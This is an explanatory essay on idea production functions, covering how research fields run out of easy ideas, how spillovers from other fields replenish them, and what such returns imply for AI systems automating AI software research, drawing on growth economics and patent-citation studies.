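# Fishing-out in single research fields, spillovers between fields, and the returns to AI software research

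## How growth models describe research that builds on past research

A research field can run short of ideas while the rest of science keeps supplying it with new ones. In chess programming, for example, each gain in playing strength may take programmers more work than the last, yet the open-source engine Stockfish improved in a single jump in 2020. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, attribute that jump to neural networks, a technique with a long history outside chess. A forecast of chess engines' progress based on how fast chess programming is running out of ideas would therefore differ from one based on the pace of the wider science behind it. The choice between these two approaches matters more for AI software, because AI systems may come to do the software research themselves. AI software here means the algorithms and training methods that determine how much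 an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do take over this research, whether progress speeds up or dwindles will depend on how quickly the ideas run out.

Economists who study long-run growth describe how research builds on past research with an equation called the idea production function. It grew out of work by Paul Romer, who in 1990 built a growth model around the fact that any number of people can use an idea at the same time. For example, a million workers can run a spreadsheet that a programmer wrote once. In Romer's model and others of its kind, more research means faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Most later work on the question, including work on AI, starts from Jones's model.

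### The equation, one symbol at a time

For a single field the equation is

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. For a chess engine, A can be the factor by which programmers have cut the computing time needed for a given playing strength. The left-hand side is a percentage rate, so a rise in A from 100 to 102 counts as the same progress as a rise from 1,000 to 1,020, since both are 2%.

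R is the research effort in the field, such as the number of people working on it. The constant θ only sets the overall pace.

The parallel-effort exponent, λ, determines how much faster discovery goes when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress per year. When λ is below 1, doubling them less than doubles progress, mostly because some researchers discover the same things. At λ = 0.5, for example, progress speeds up by only 41%. Jones and Vollrath's textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* calls this effect "stepping on toes" and compares it to traffic, where each driver slows the others a little without taking that into account.

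The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast percentage progress gets harder as the level of technology, A, rises. If β = 0, progress does not get harder. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed research effort can produce.

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A turns percentage progress into absolute progress:

new technology per year = θ · R^λ · A^φ, where φ = 1 − β

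This φ is the knowledge-feedback exponent. The two forms are the same equation, and Jones (2021) admits in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he switches between them from paper to paper. Readers have to check which form an author is using, since a high β means the same thing as a low φ.

The exponent φ combines two opposite effects. Existing knowledge helps later discovery, as calculus, the laser and the integrated circuit did. Economists call this standing on shoulders, after Newton's remark about giants. But researchers also tend to find the obvious ideas first, which leaves harder ones for later. This is called fishing-out, and Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares it to a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. φ measures only the net effect, so a field with φ near zero may have little of either effect or a great deal of both.

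When φ is below 0, fishing-out dominates. At φ = −1, doubling the technology level halves what a given research team adds in a year and cuts its percentage progress to a quarter.

At φ = 0 the two effects cancel. Jones and Vollrath imagine researchers who produce 100 new ideas every year. As the stock of ideas grows, 100 ideas become an ever smaller fraction of it, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

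When φ is between 0 and 1, the standing-on-shoulders effect dominates. Each generation of researchers adds more than the last, but not enough more to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. At φ = 0.5, doubling the level of technology raises a team's yearly addition by 41% but lowers its percentage progress by 29%. "Ideas are getting harder to find" usually means that β is above zero, so it includes this case, even though researchers are becoming more productive in absolute terms.

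The difference between the two measures has caused disagreement. An essay in an OECD book describes crop yields whose growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year under constant research effort. On one reading, this is a clear case of ideas getting harder to find. Others object that the same effort kept adding the same absolute amount to yields. Both sides are describing φ = 0 and β = 1 in the notation used here, but they disagree about which form of the equation to focus on. Questions about exponential growth require the percentage form.

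Romer's original model sets φ = 1. Research productivity then rises in proportion to knowledge, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, and a growing number of researchers makes the growth rate itself rise. Jones and Vollrath reject this value for the advanced economies because research effort rose enormously over the last century while American growth stayed close to 1.8% a year. The same evidence counts against values above 1, where growth would accelerate even with a fixed number of researchers. But this evidence is about whole economies and does not determine φ for any one field.

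### Steady growth

With β above zero, technology can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if research effort keeps growing too. The required relation between the two growth rates follows from balanced growth, in which each quantity grows at its own constant rate.

On such a path the left-hand side of the equation, the growth rate of A, is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant as well. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The product stands still only if these two cancel:

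λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the percentage gain in technology for each 1% growth in research effort. If research effort grows 4% a year and r is 0.5, technology grows 2% a year. At those rates, research effort doubles about every 17.5 years and technology about every 35, so each doubling of technology requires a fourfold increase in research effort.

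The path is also stable. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 2, so that r = 0.5, and technology is growing at 3% instead of 2%. The first term raises the growth rate by 4% a year (4% of its own value, not four percentage points) and the second lowers it by 6%, so the rate falls back towards 2%. A field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 has the same r and also settles at 2%, but more slowly.

A one-off expansion of research therefore raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Growth economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. If a government permanently doubles the number of researchers, and their number then keeps growing at 4% a year as before, technology grows faster for a while and ends up about 41% above where it would have been (2 raised to the power r). Its growth rate then returns to 2% a year.

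If research effort stops growing, the growth rate of technology declines towards zero, although the level keeps rising without limit. Jones (2021) shows that if research effort shrinks, technology approaches a finite ceiling. For example, if λ = 1, β = 2, technology is growing at 2% a year today and the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year from now on, the ceiling is about 2.2 times the present level.

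### When AI does the research

These models take research effort as given, determined ultimately by the number of people available. Automating research changes this, because better software then increases research effort.

The simplest version comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Let A be the amount of research work, in hours of human-equivalent labour, that AI software delivers per unit of computing. Let c be the stock of computing power, and hold it fixed. If AI systems do all the research, then

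R = c · A

Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as technology advances. Better software does more research, which improves software at an increasing percentage rate. In the model, technology reaches infinity in finite time, which is what "explosive growth" means here. If λ is smaller than β, the exponent is negative. Software keeps improving, but each improvement leads to less than proportional further progress, so the growth rate declines. If the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the growth rate is constant.

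Software that is 1% better supplies 1% more research effort, which can support a technology level r% higher. When r is above 1, this gain is larger than the original 1%, so the next round starts from a larger gain.

To illustrate how far the cases diverge, suppose λ is 1 and software initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year.

| Growth rate of A | β = 0.75 (r = 1.33) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
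|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After 10 years | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| After 15 years | 80% | 20% | 11% |
| After 20 years | infinite | 20% | 10% |

Epoch AI takes the labels "foom" and "fizzle" for the outer two columns from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and treats the middle column as a knife-edge case too unlikely to dwell on. "Fizzle" is a somewhat pessimistic label, since software in that column is still 16 times better after 20 years.

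No real technology becomes infinite. Jones (2021), writing about a related model, considers the possibility that there is a best possible idea, in which case explosive growth would take technology to that maximum in finite time and then stop. So r above 1 is best read as meaning that growth accelerates on the way to any such maximum. The model does not specify where the maximum is.

The threshold also depends on the units of A. Measuring technology as the square of A would double every percentage gain, and therefore double r, without any change in the world. The threshold is 1 only when a 1% rise in A means that the same computers do 1% more research work. Epoch AI points out that some common measures of software progress, such as the computation or data needed to train a system, do not exactly meet this condition.

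Holding c fixed is conservative, because research effort would rise faster if the stock of computers grew along with software. But the model also assumes that progress comes from thinking alone. Software researchers also run experiments, and if better software does little to reduce the computation those experiments use, the model overstates the case for an explosion. Epoch AI raises this objection to its own model. It seems more serious than the fixed stock of computers, because a shortage of computing for experiments could hold progress back even with r above 1.

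The threshold r = 1 is specific to this feedback loop. Jones (2021) analyses another, in which machines take over a share α of research tasks and the economy keeps using its growing output to build more machines. In that model, if λ is 1, growth explodes once α reaches β. If β is two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research tasks would therefore be enough. The two results are compatible because the stock of machines grows in Jones's model, whereas Epoch AI holds it fixed.

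### What counts as a field

In this equation, a field is a body of research of any size with a measurable level of technology and research effort. Jones wrote the equation for the TFP of an economy, and other researchers have since applied it to single technologies, such as computer hardware, crops and medicine. Jones (2021) uses it for both the whole American economy and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link several such fields in a network in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

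Deciding which research to count as part of a field is harder than the algebra makes it look. For chess engines, Erdil and colleagues see a case for counting only the people who work on the leading engines, and a case for counting everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, including Jones, wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they could not assemble a data series covering all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

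The same problem arises with countries. Jones (2021) warns against fitting the equation to a single small country, because Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only through ideas their own researchers invent. Chess programs are similar. If R counts only chess programmers but A includes improvements from neural networks, the equation attributes other people's work to the programmers.

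## How a field uses up its easy ideas and how other fields supply new ones

Separating what chess programmers discovered from what they borrowed requires a model in which discovery and borrowing work differently. One such model, from economics, treats research as a search in which researchers try candidate ideas and keep the best one found so far. Their own effort determines how many candidates they try, while knowledge from other fields changes how good the candidates are.

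Evenson and Kislev (1976) developed this approach in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* after studying sugarcane breeding. A breeder who tests a new seedling in effect draws one yield at random from a distribution of possible yields. Farmers switch to the seedling only if it beats the best existing variety. Each success raises the yield the next seedling has to beat, so successes become rarer even when breeders work as hard as before.

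Records from a sugar cane breeding station in Barbados show one approach running out of easy gains and a new one supplying more. The station began crossing cane plants at random in 1880. This produced ten commercially important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the station started a second programme, in which breeders chose the parent plants for particular traits, and by 1939 it had released 14 important varieties. During the same decade the old programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for every success. The new one tested about 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so good varieties were already becoming harder to find there too.

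This comparison of research programmes is unusually well controlled because both programmes worked on the same crop at the same station in the same decade. But the new programme's varieties probably raised the standard that the old programme's seedlings had to meet. That would make random crossing look more depleted than its own past successes had made it.

### How the best draw improves

If research draws ideas at random from a fixed pool, the hundredth draw has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to record temperatures, which become rarer the longer the weather records go back. The rule holds for any continuous distribution if the draws are independent, so improvements become rarer at the same rate in every field that searches an unchanging pool. Fields differ in the size of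 each improvement, which depends on how common outstanding ideas are (the upper tail of the distribution).

The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of candidates better than x is x^(−α), where α is the tail index. If α is 2, a quarter of the candidates better than 10 are also better than 20. A higher α means a thinner tail, with fewer outstanding candidates.

After N draws, the best one lies around the level that one candidate in N exceeds. Setting A^(−α) equal to 1/N gives

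A = N^(1/α)

With α = 2, 100 draws yield a technology level of about 10, 400 draws about 20, and 1,600 draws about 40. Each doubling of the technology level takes four times as many total draws.

The idea production function follows from this. Let each researcher make one draw a year, so that N rises by R a year and its growth rate is R/N. Technology grows 1/α times as fast as N, and N equals A^α, so

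growth rate of A = (1/α) · R · A^(−α)

The difficulty exponent β therefore equals α, the parallel-effort exponent λ is 1, and the returns to research are r = 1/α. A field with α = 2 has r = 0.5 and φ = −1. The original papers use different notation. Jones writes β for the tail index, and Kortum's working paper writes λ for its reciprocal, which is r here.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses the Pareto case to explain why patenting stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply. New records arrive for each product at the rate R/N, where R is research effort and N is the cumulative number of draws. If research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative draws eventually grow at that rate too, so the ratio stops changing and a growing research workforce produces a constant flow of patents. Productivity still grows steadily, because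 under a Pareto distribution the average percentage improvement from a new record is the same at every level of technology. With α = 2, half of all records beat the previous best by more than 41%, whether that best was 10 or 1,000. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), proves that no other distribution has this property.

The patent evidence is weaker than it looked in the 1990s. Kortum pointed out that patents per unit of research spending had fallen in every American manufacturing industry with available data, so a shift towards industries that patent little did not explain the decline. He also found no sign in surveys of research managers that firms had begun to patent a smaller share of their inventions. But he counted only domestic inventors' patents. Jones cites evidence that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic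 publications have all risen substantially, which is hard to reconcile with a constant flow of records.

### When outstanding ideas are rarer

A Pareto distribution has a thicker tail than an exponential distribution, in which the share of candidates above x falls by a constant factor with every unit added to x rather than with every doubling of x. The best of N exponential draws grows only with the logarithm of N, so doubling the technology level requires squaring the number of draws. The normal distribution has an even thinner tail.

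| Distribution of candidates | Best of N draws grows with | Draws needed to double the level reached after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1 | N | 2,000 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | square root of N | 4,000 |
| Pareto, α = 4 | fourth root of N | 16,000 |
| Exponential | log N | 1 million |
| Normal (average of zero) | square root of log N | about 3 billion |

In the thin-tailed cases, β is also not constant. For an exponential distribution, the difficulty exponent is 1 + ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so it rises from about 8 after 1,000 draws to about 15 after a million. Estimating a single β from such a field's past would therefore underestimate how hard its future progress will be. Economists usually assume a constant β because it is convenient and fits the steady growth of whole economies, but neither is a strong reason to expect a constant β in a single field.

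### How another field refills the pool

An inflow changes the distribution itself. In the Pareto case, let X be the value of the worst possible candidate, which has been 1 so far. All candidates scale with X, so the share of them better than x is (X/x)^α and

A = X · N^(1/α)

Suppose chemists invent a fertiliser that doubles the yield of every crop variety, including the ones farmers already grow. X doubles, so A doubles, even though the plant breeders have tested no additional seedlings.

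Many inflows improve only the candidates that researchers have not yet tried. The old variety stays the same until a new one beats it. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* shows that records then arrive at a rate proportional to (X/A)^α. With α = 2, doubling X makes them arrive four times as fast at first, but the effect wears off as A rises. If the field has already made 1,000 draws, doubling its technology would take 3,000 more draws from the old distribution, but only 750 from the improved one.

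For inflows of this kind, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = (1/α) · R · X^α · A^(−α)

The field's own difficulty exponent is still α. But if X rises as fast as A, the last two terms cancel, and a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. If X rises half as fast as A in percentage terms, the data from a field with β = 2 will look like data from a field with β = 1. An economist who ignored the inflow would conclude that r is 1, when research within the field has an r of only 0.5.

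Kortum's patent figures suggest that new ideas did not fully replace those used up in American manufacturing. If X had kept pace with A, patents per researcher would have stayed constant instead of falling. His 1994 model omits spillovers for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant. He proposed a shifting distribution as the natural way to add them.

In some versions of the model, other fields determine a field's entire long-run growth rate. Evenson and Kislev assume an exponential distribution whose lower limit rises by a fixed amount each period because of basic research, while applied researchers run a fixed number of trials. Suppose the limit rises by 0.1 per period and the average candidate lies 1 above it. Technology settles about 2.3 above the limit with one trial per period and about 3.0 above it with two. In both cases it then rises by 0.1 per period, like the limit.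 Doubling applied research therefore raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, although technology would not improve without any applied research. This result is extreme because it combines a thin tail with constant research effort. In the Pareto case, a field whose research effort keeps growing can sustain growth without any inflow of ideas from other fields.

### Four kinds of inflow

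Evenson and Kislev distinguish three effects of basic research: it can raise a distribution's average, widen its spread or open up a new distribution. Sorting inflows by what the supplier field provides (theory, tools, components or cheaper inputs) is more useful for tracing where a field's progress came from.

**New theory** shows researchers where to look. Cane growers long did not know that sugarcane could reproduce sexually. They propagated it from cuttings, which are genetically identical to the parent, so nearly every candidate yielded about as much as the existing crop. Once botanists discovered the conditions that make cane flower, breeders could draw from all possible crosses. The average cross was not necessarily better, but yields varied far more, which helps when breeders keep only the best result.

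**New instruments and tools** let researchers produce or examine candidates they could not reach before. A flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror blurred its images, so scientists sharpened them with image-processing algorithms that doctors later used in early screening for disease (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci 2026, *Bridging Distant Ideas*). A tool seldom replaces the receiving field's own work. The economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn breeding the "invention of a method of invention", but Evenson and Kislev (2005) stress that each region still needed its own breeding programme to develop varieties suited to local conditions. This local work corresponds to the 750 further draws in the model.

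New components give researchers more to combine. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If each component can be in or out of a recipe, N components make 2^N recipes, so ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. Doubling the number of components therefore squares the number of recipes, which is enough to double the level of technology if the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution. Jones uses this to show that growth can remain steady even when outstanding ideas are much rarer than under a Pareto distribution, provided the number of components researchers have evaluated keeps growing exponentially.

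A field with twenty ingredients that acquires one more has about a million new combinations to consider, and evaluating them is the hard part. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, his fellow economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), as Jones summarises it, concludes that possible combinations multiply so fast that growth is soon limited by the capacity to process them rather than by their number. That seems the more realistic view for a single field, which has a limited number of people to test things. New components therefore help mainly when researchers have some way to tell which combinations are worth testing.

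There is some evidence that recombination matters in practice. In a patent study that Jones cites, Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that new combinations of existing technologies accounted for half of American patents in the 1800s and over three-quarters in recent decades.

**Cheaper research inputs** don't change the distribution but allow more draws for the same money. With α = 2, halving the cost of a draw doubles the number a field can make on a fixed budget, which eventually puts its technology 41% above where it would otherwise have been. The cost would have to fall by three-quarters to match an inflow that doubles the value of every candidate.

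Lower costs can also reopen fields that researchers had abandoned. In Evenson and Kislev's model, search stops when the expected benefit of one more trial is less than its cost, so whether a technology is exhausted depends on prices as well as on what remains to be found. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, is a recent example of a cheaper input. According to Hill and Stein (2026), as reported by Bazzichi and colleagues, basic research increased on proteins whose structures were previously unavailable, relative to proteins whose structures scientists already knew.

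These categories overlap, and AlphaFold2 could equally well count as a tool. For measurement, the most important distinction is between inflows that improve a field's technology directly and those that make its own research more productive, because a field that stopped doing research would still benefit from the first kind but not the second.

*On the Sources and Significance of Interindustry Differences in Technological Opportunities* (Klevorick, Levin and colleagues, 1995) divides the sources of an industry's opportunities differently, into advances in science, technology from outside the industry, and feedback from the industry's own earlier progress. The feedback is the "standing on shoulders" effect within a single field, so it belongs in the field's own φ. Science and outside technology are inflows, and a change in either can speed up an industry's progress even if its φ stays the same.

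### Industries that slow down in an economy that does not

Long before these models, economists noticed that an industry's growth tends to slow as it matures, while the economy as a whole keeps growing. Simon Kuznets documented the pattern in *Secular Movements in Production and Prices* (1930), and economists later called it the retardation thesis. One of his explanations was that technical progress within an industry slows as its main processes approach perfection. Meanwhile, new industries become the source of growth.

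Kuznets studied output, which can slow for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Consumers may already have as much of a product as they want, or foreign producers may take over the market. His observation is therefore compatible with fishing-out in single fields but does not measure β.

In a version of Evenson and Kislev's model with many technologies, overall progress can stay steady even though every field is eventually depleted. Each new technology gives researchers a new distribution to search, which they do until further trials are no longer worthwhile, and then they move to another technology. In the steady state, new technologies appear as fast as old ones run out. A higher rate of basic discovery leads researchers to abandon each technology sooner, because better opportunities elsewhere raise the cost of their time. Progress in a single technology can therefore end early even when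 science as a whole is advancing.

What counts as a shift in the distribution depends on how broadly the field is defined. For the whole economy, Jones assumes one fixed distribution of all possible technologies, which people discover in a certain order. The smartphone had to wait for telephones, radio and semiconductors. Semiconductors were always part of that distribution, so discovering them was ordinary search. If the field is only telephone engineering, however, they were an inflow from another field that changed which phones were possible.

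### Depletion and crowding

A field can also slow down because too many people are working on it at once. The parameter λ captures this effect, while β captures depletion. In the search model with independent draws, 1,000 draws in one year produce the same best result, on average, as 1,000 draws spread over a decade, which is why λ came out as 1. It falls below 1 when teams working at the same time test the same candidates or cannot learn from each other's results.

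Crowding goes away when researchers leave, since those who remain immediately become more productive. Depletion stays, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied a form of crowding that has more to do with readers' limited attention than with duplicated research. Using 90 million papers in 241 subjects, they compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. They argue that overloaded readers rely on well-known papers to make sense of new ones, and that when new ideas arrive quickly, they keep each other from catching on.

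Citation patterns are consistent with this account. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields, with the correlation between one year's ranking and the next rising from 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 for one with 100,000.

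Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the older papers it built on. In the table, highly disruptive papers are those in the top 5% on this measure. The last column multiplies their share by the number of papers.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
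| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A hundredfold increase in papers is associated with about a sevenfold increase in highly disruptive papers, so their number rises even though their share falls sharply. If highly disruptive papers were a fair measure of progress, and total papers a fair measure of effort, λ would be about 0.4. This is a rough calculation from other people's estimates, and both assumptions are doubtful, but it suggests that crowding makes large fields less efficient without reducing their total progress.

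Large fields also tend to be older, so they have had more time to use up their easy ideas. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, and that even veteran scholars cited the established papers more often in years when their field was larger. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. Some of the apparent effect of crowding may still come from depletion, because a field's age is only a rough measure of how much it has discovered.

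### AI and the distance between combined ideas

Progress can also slow because researchers choose less ambitious combinations of ideas, a possibility that Bazzichi and colleagues model. In their model, firms choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine are, measured as a distance. Combinations of more distant ideas succeed less often, but a success adds more to knowledge and opens up further opportunities. AI performs a share of research tasks and makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones.

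This effect alone would lead firms to combine ideas that are further apart. But a successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation displaces it. AI speeds up its rivals too, and a distant breakthrough gives them more to build on. Beyond a certain degree of automation, firms may therefore choose closer combinations that rivals can exploit less. If distant breakthroughs opened no more opportunities than nearby ones, more automation would never shorten the distance.

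Knowledge growth in the model depends on how often firms succeed as well as on how much each success adds, so growth can rise even as distance shrinks. In the baseline simulation, distance peaks when AI performs about 80% of research tasks, but growth keeps rising with automation because successes become more frequent. In an alternative simulation, distant combinations bring larger gains and open more opportunities, and research firms interfere with one another less. Distance then peaks at about 25% automation and growth at about 70%. Past about 70%, further automation lowers the growth rate because the shrinking size of each success outweighs the greater frequency, though knowledge itself still increases.

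These parameter values are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model has no fishing-out, because a combination at a given distance is just as likely to succeed, and adds the same percentage, however much people already know. The slowdown comes entirely from firms' incentives. The paper suggests that stronger and longer-lasting protection for innovators could encourage more distant combinations, but this would not help a depleted field.

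Bazzichi and colleagues also discuss two papers by Joshua Gans whose models predict a different order of events. In these models, moderately capable AI favours incremental research, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to pursue more novel work. For empirical evidence, Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.63%. Competition could produce this pattern by pushing scientists back to nearby ideas. A simpler possible explanation is that AI works best on topics with plentiful data, and scientists who use it may choose such topics regardless of what their rivals do.

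## How much knowledge crosses between fields

In the search model, an inflow from another field can be large or negligible, so only data can show how much it matters. The quantity to measure is the cross-field exponent, φ_ij, which records how strongly the technology of field j raises the rate of discovery in field i. For a field with one supplier, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A_i = θ · R_i^λ · A_i^(−β) · A_j^(φ_ij)

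If φ_ij is 0.5, a 10% rise in the supplier's technology lets the same researchers in field i progress about 5% faster, for example 2.1% a year instead of 2%.

Few fields have comparable measures of technology, so economists mostly count patents instead. A patent lists earlier patents related to the invention, and these citations give a rough record of which fields draw on which. Most citations stay within a field. Huang's *Technology Network, Innovation and Growth* divides American patents into 37 fields and finds that on average 39% of a field's citations go to other fields, ranging from 17% to about 67%.

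### Predicting one field's patents from another's

Citation shares measure how much fields borrow from each other, but not whether borrowing speeds up invention. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) tested this in *Innovation Network*, using 1.8 million American patents from 1975 to 2004. From the citations up to 1994, they calculated how often patents in one field cited patents in another, separately for each lag from one to ten years. They then multiplied these rates by the cited fields' later patent counts to predict each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004. In the main version, the prediction for a field uses only what other fields had patented at least a year earlier.

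Growth in one field can follow growth in the fields it draws on. "Nuclear & X-rays" and "Chemicals: Coating" patented at similar rates in 1975–1984. The first drew about a quarter of its outside knowledge, as measured by citations, from electrical measuring and testing. The second depended to a similar degree on a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Between 1985 and 1994, patenting grew much more in miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measuring. In the decade after 1995, coating grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

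Across 36 fields, 10% more expected patenting went with about 8% more actual patenting, and the predictions accounted for 55% of the variation. Much of this could reflect size, because large fields tend to stay large. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also compared each field with its own average and removed changes common to all fields in a given year. In that comparison, 10% more expected patenting went with 8.5% more actual patenting, with a 95% range of roughly 5% to 12%, but the predictions explained only 14% of the variation. With 353 narrower patent classes, the increase in actual patenting fell to 3–4%, perhaps partly because small classes have noisier patent counts.

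The comparison could still mislead if a boom raised patenting in several linked fields at once. But citations between two fields are often lopsided, so under a shared boom, patenting in receiver fields should predict patenting in supplier fields about as well as the reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the effect ran mainly from suppliers to receivers. A shared boom is therefore less likely to be the full explanation, although a boom that reached supplier fields first would produce the same pattern.

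A more serious limitation is that the results depend on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data. The estimates therefore partly measure how computing spread through other technologies in the 1990s, and may overstate how much knowledge flows between a typical pair of fields.

Almost all of the effect comes from a few closely linked classes. The table groups each class's suppliers by how often the class cited them before 1995.

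| Source of expected patenting | Extra patenting for each extra 1% expected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most-cited supplier classes | 0.30% | ± 0.11 |
| Next ten | 0.07% | ± 0.15 |
| All other classes | −0.06% | ± 0.11 |

Only the first row differs clearly from zero. "Close" here means linked by citations, not similar in subject. Nearly half of the citations to the top ten classes went to a different broad category of technology, for example from drugs to chemistry. The share of citations from outside an invention's own patent class also grows over time, from 38% one year after the invention to 49% after ten years. A study that follows inventions for only a year or two will therefore underestimate how much other fields gain from them.

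### Fields that supply and fields that receive

Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, extended this work to the whole world, using more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities. Inventors often patent the same invention in several countries, so Liu and Ma counted only the first filing and credited it with the citations of all the others. They measured the link from each of 131 technology classes to every other as a share of citations. If 30% of the citations in class i go to class j, the link from i to j is 0.3.

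These knowledge links hardly change over a decade. In the United States, their correlation with the links between industries that buy each other's products is only 0.32, so an industry may get its ideas from different industries than the ones that supply its materials.

The network is very unequal. Computing, semiconductors, medical science and a few other central fields receive a large share of citations from every other field but cite few fields outside this group. Liu and Ma summarise each field's direct and indirect importance in a centrality score. The top field's score is about twice that of the fifth, ten times that of the twentieth and thirty times that of the fiftieth.

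The broad division between suppliers and receivers seems more reliable than the ranking of individual fields. Medical science comes first in Liu and Ma's network, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues place drugs at the edge of theirs. The results differ partly because medical science is a much broader class than drugs, and partly because Liu and Ma's score includes a field's citations to itself, so a self-contained field can rank highly without supplying much to others.

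Past progress in a field that mostly receives knowledge from other fields is a poor measure of how productive its own researchers are. It is a better measure in a central field, although in a category as broad as "computing", any borrowing between specialities is counted as the field's own work.

Liu and Ma also tested whether more patenting by suppliers leads to more patenting by receivers. For each of 95 American industries, they built an index of patents from other industries over the previous ten years, weighted by citation shares. Holding an industry's own research spending constant, 1% more of this upstream knowledge was associated with 0.56% more patents. Patents in the industries that cited an industry had no detectable effect on its own patenting, which again suggests that knowledge flows in one direction. Liu and Ma call this effect "precisely zero", but its 95% range runs from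 about −0.41 to 0.19, so a modest effect is possible.

Liu and Ma used differences in research taxes between American states to separate cause from coincidence. Industries concentrate in different states, so a state's tax change makes research cheaper for some industries than for others, for reasons largely unrelated to new scientific opportunities. Using only the changes in upstream patenting predicted from these taxes, they estimated a response of 0.58%, almost the same as before. The 95% range is wide, about 0.06% to 1.1%, so the result is much stronger evidence that spillovers exist than of their size.

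The worldwide estimate is smaller, at 0.16%, or 0.23% with the tax method. Liu and Ma suggest that language, culture and technology unsuited to local conditions slow the spread of knowledge across borders. Their statistical method probably also lowers the estimate. It compares a field in one country with the same field in other countries in the same year, so it misses any advance that helps the field everywhere at once. The figure therefore probably understates how much fields gain from widely shared knowledge.

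### Following research grants into other fields

Grants offer a cleaner test when chance decides who gets them. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the applications. The NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then each fund their own applications in rank order until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, luck largely determines whether a research area gets slightly more or less money than expected.

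Azoulay and colleagues added up these windfalls and shortfalls for each of about 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year. They then traced the grants to the articles they supported, and the articles to the patents that cited them. They preferred patents' citations of articles to citations between patents because patent examiners, rather than inventors, add many of the latter. The two citation networks above also have this weakness.

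An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms (95% range about zero to 5.3), or roughly one for every two to three grants. This count includes related patents that do not cite NIH research, so it allows for the possibility that public money replaces private research. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so earlier studies that looked for benefits only within the funded disease would have missed them.

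That half does not measure how much knowledge crosses between scientific fields, because a discovery about how cells signal to each other might lead to patents on both cancer and diabetes while remaining part of the same science. On the other hand, Azoulay and colleagues count only patents by pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, so they miss most uses in other industries. Their citation links also miss knowledge that spreads when a firm hires an NIH-funded scientist. The finding does show that researchers and funders often cannot tell in advance where a discovery will be useful.

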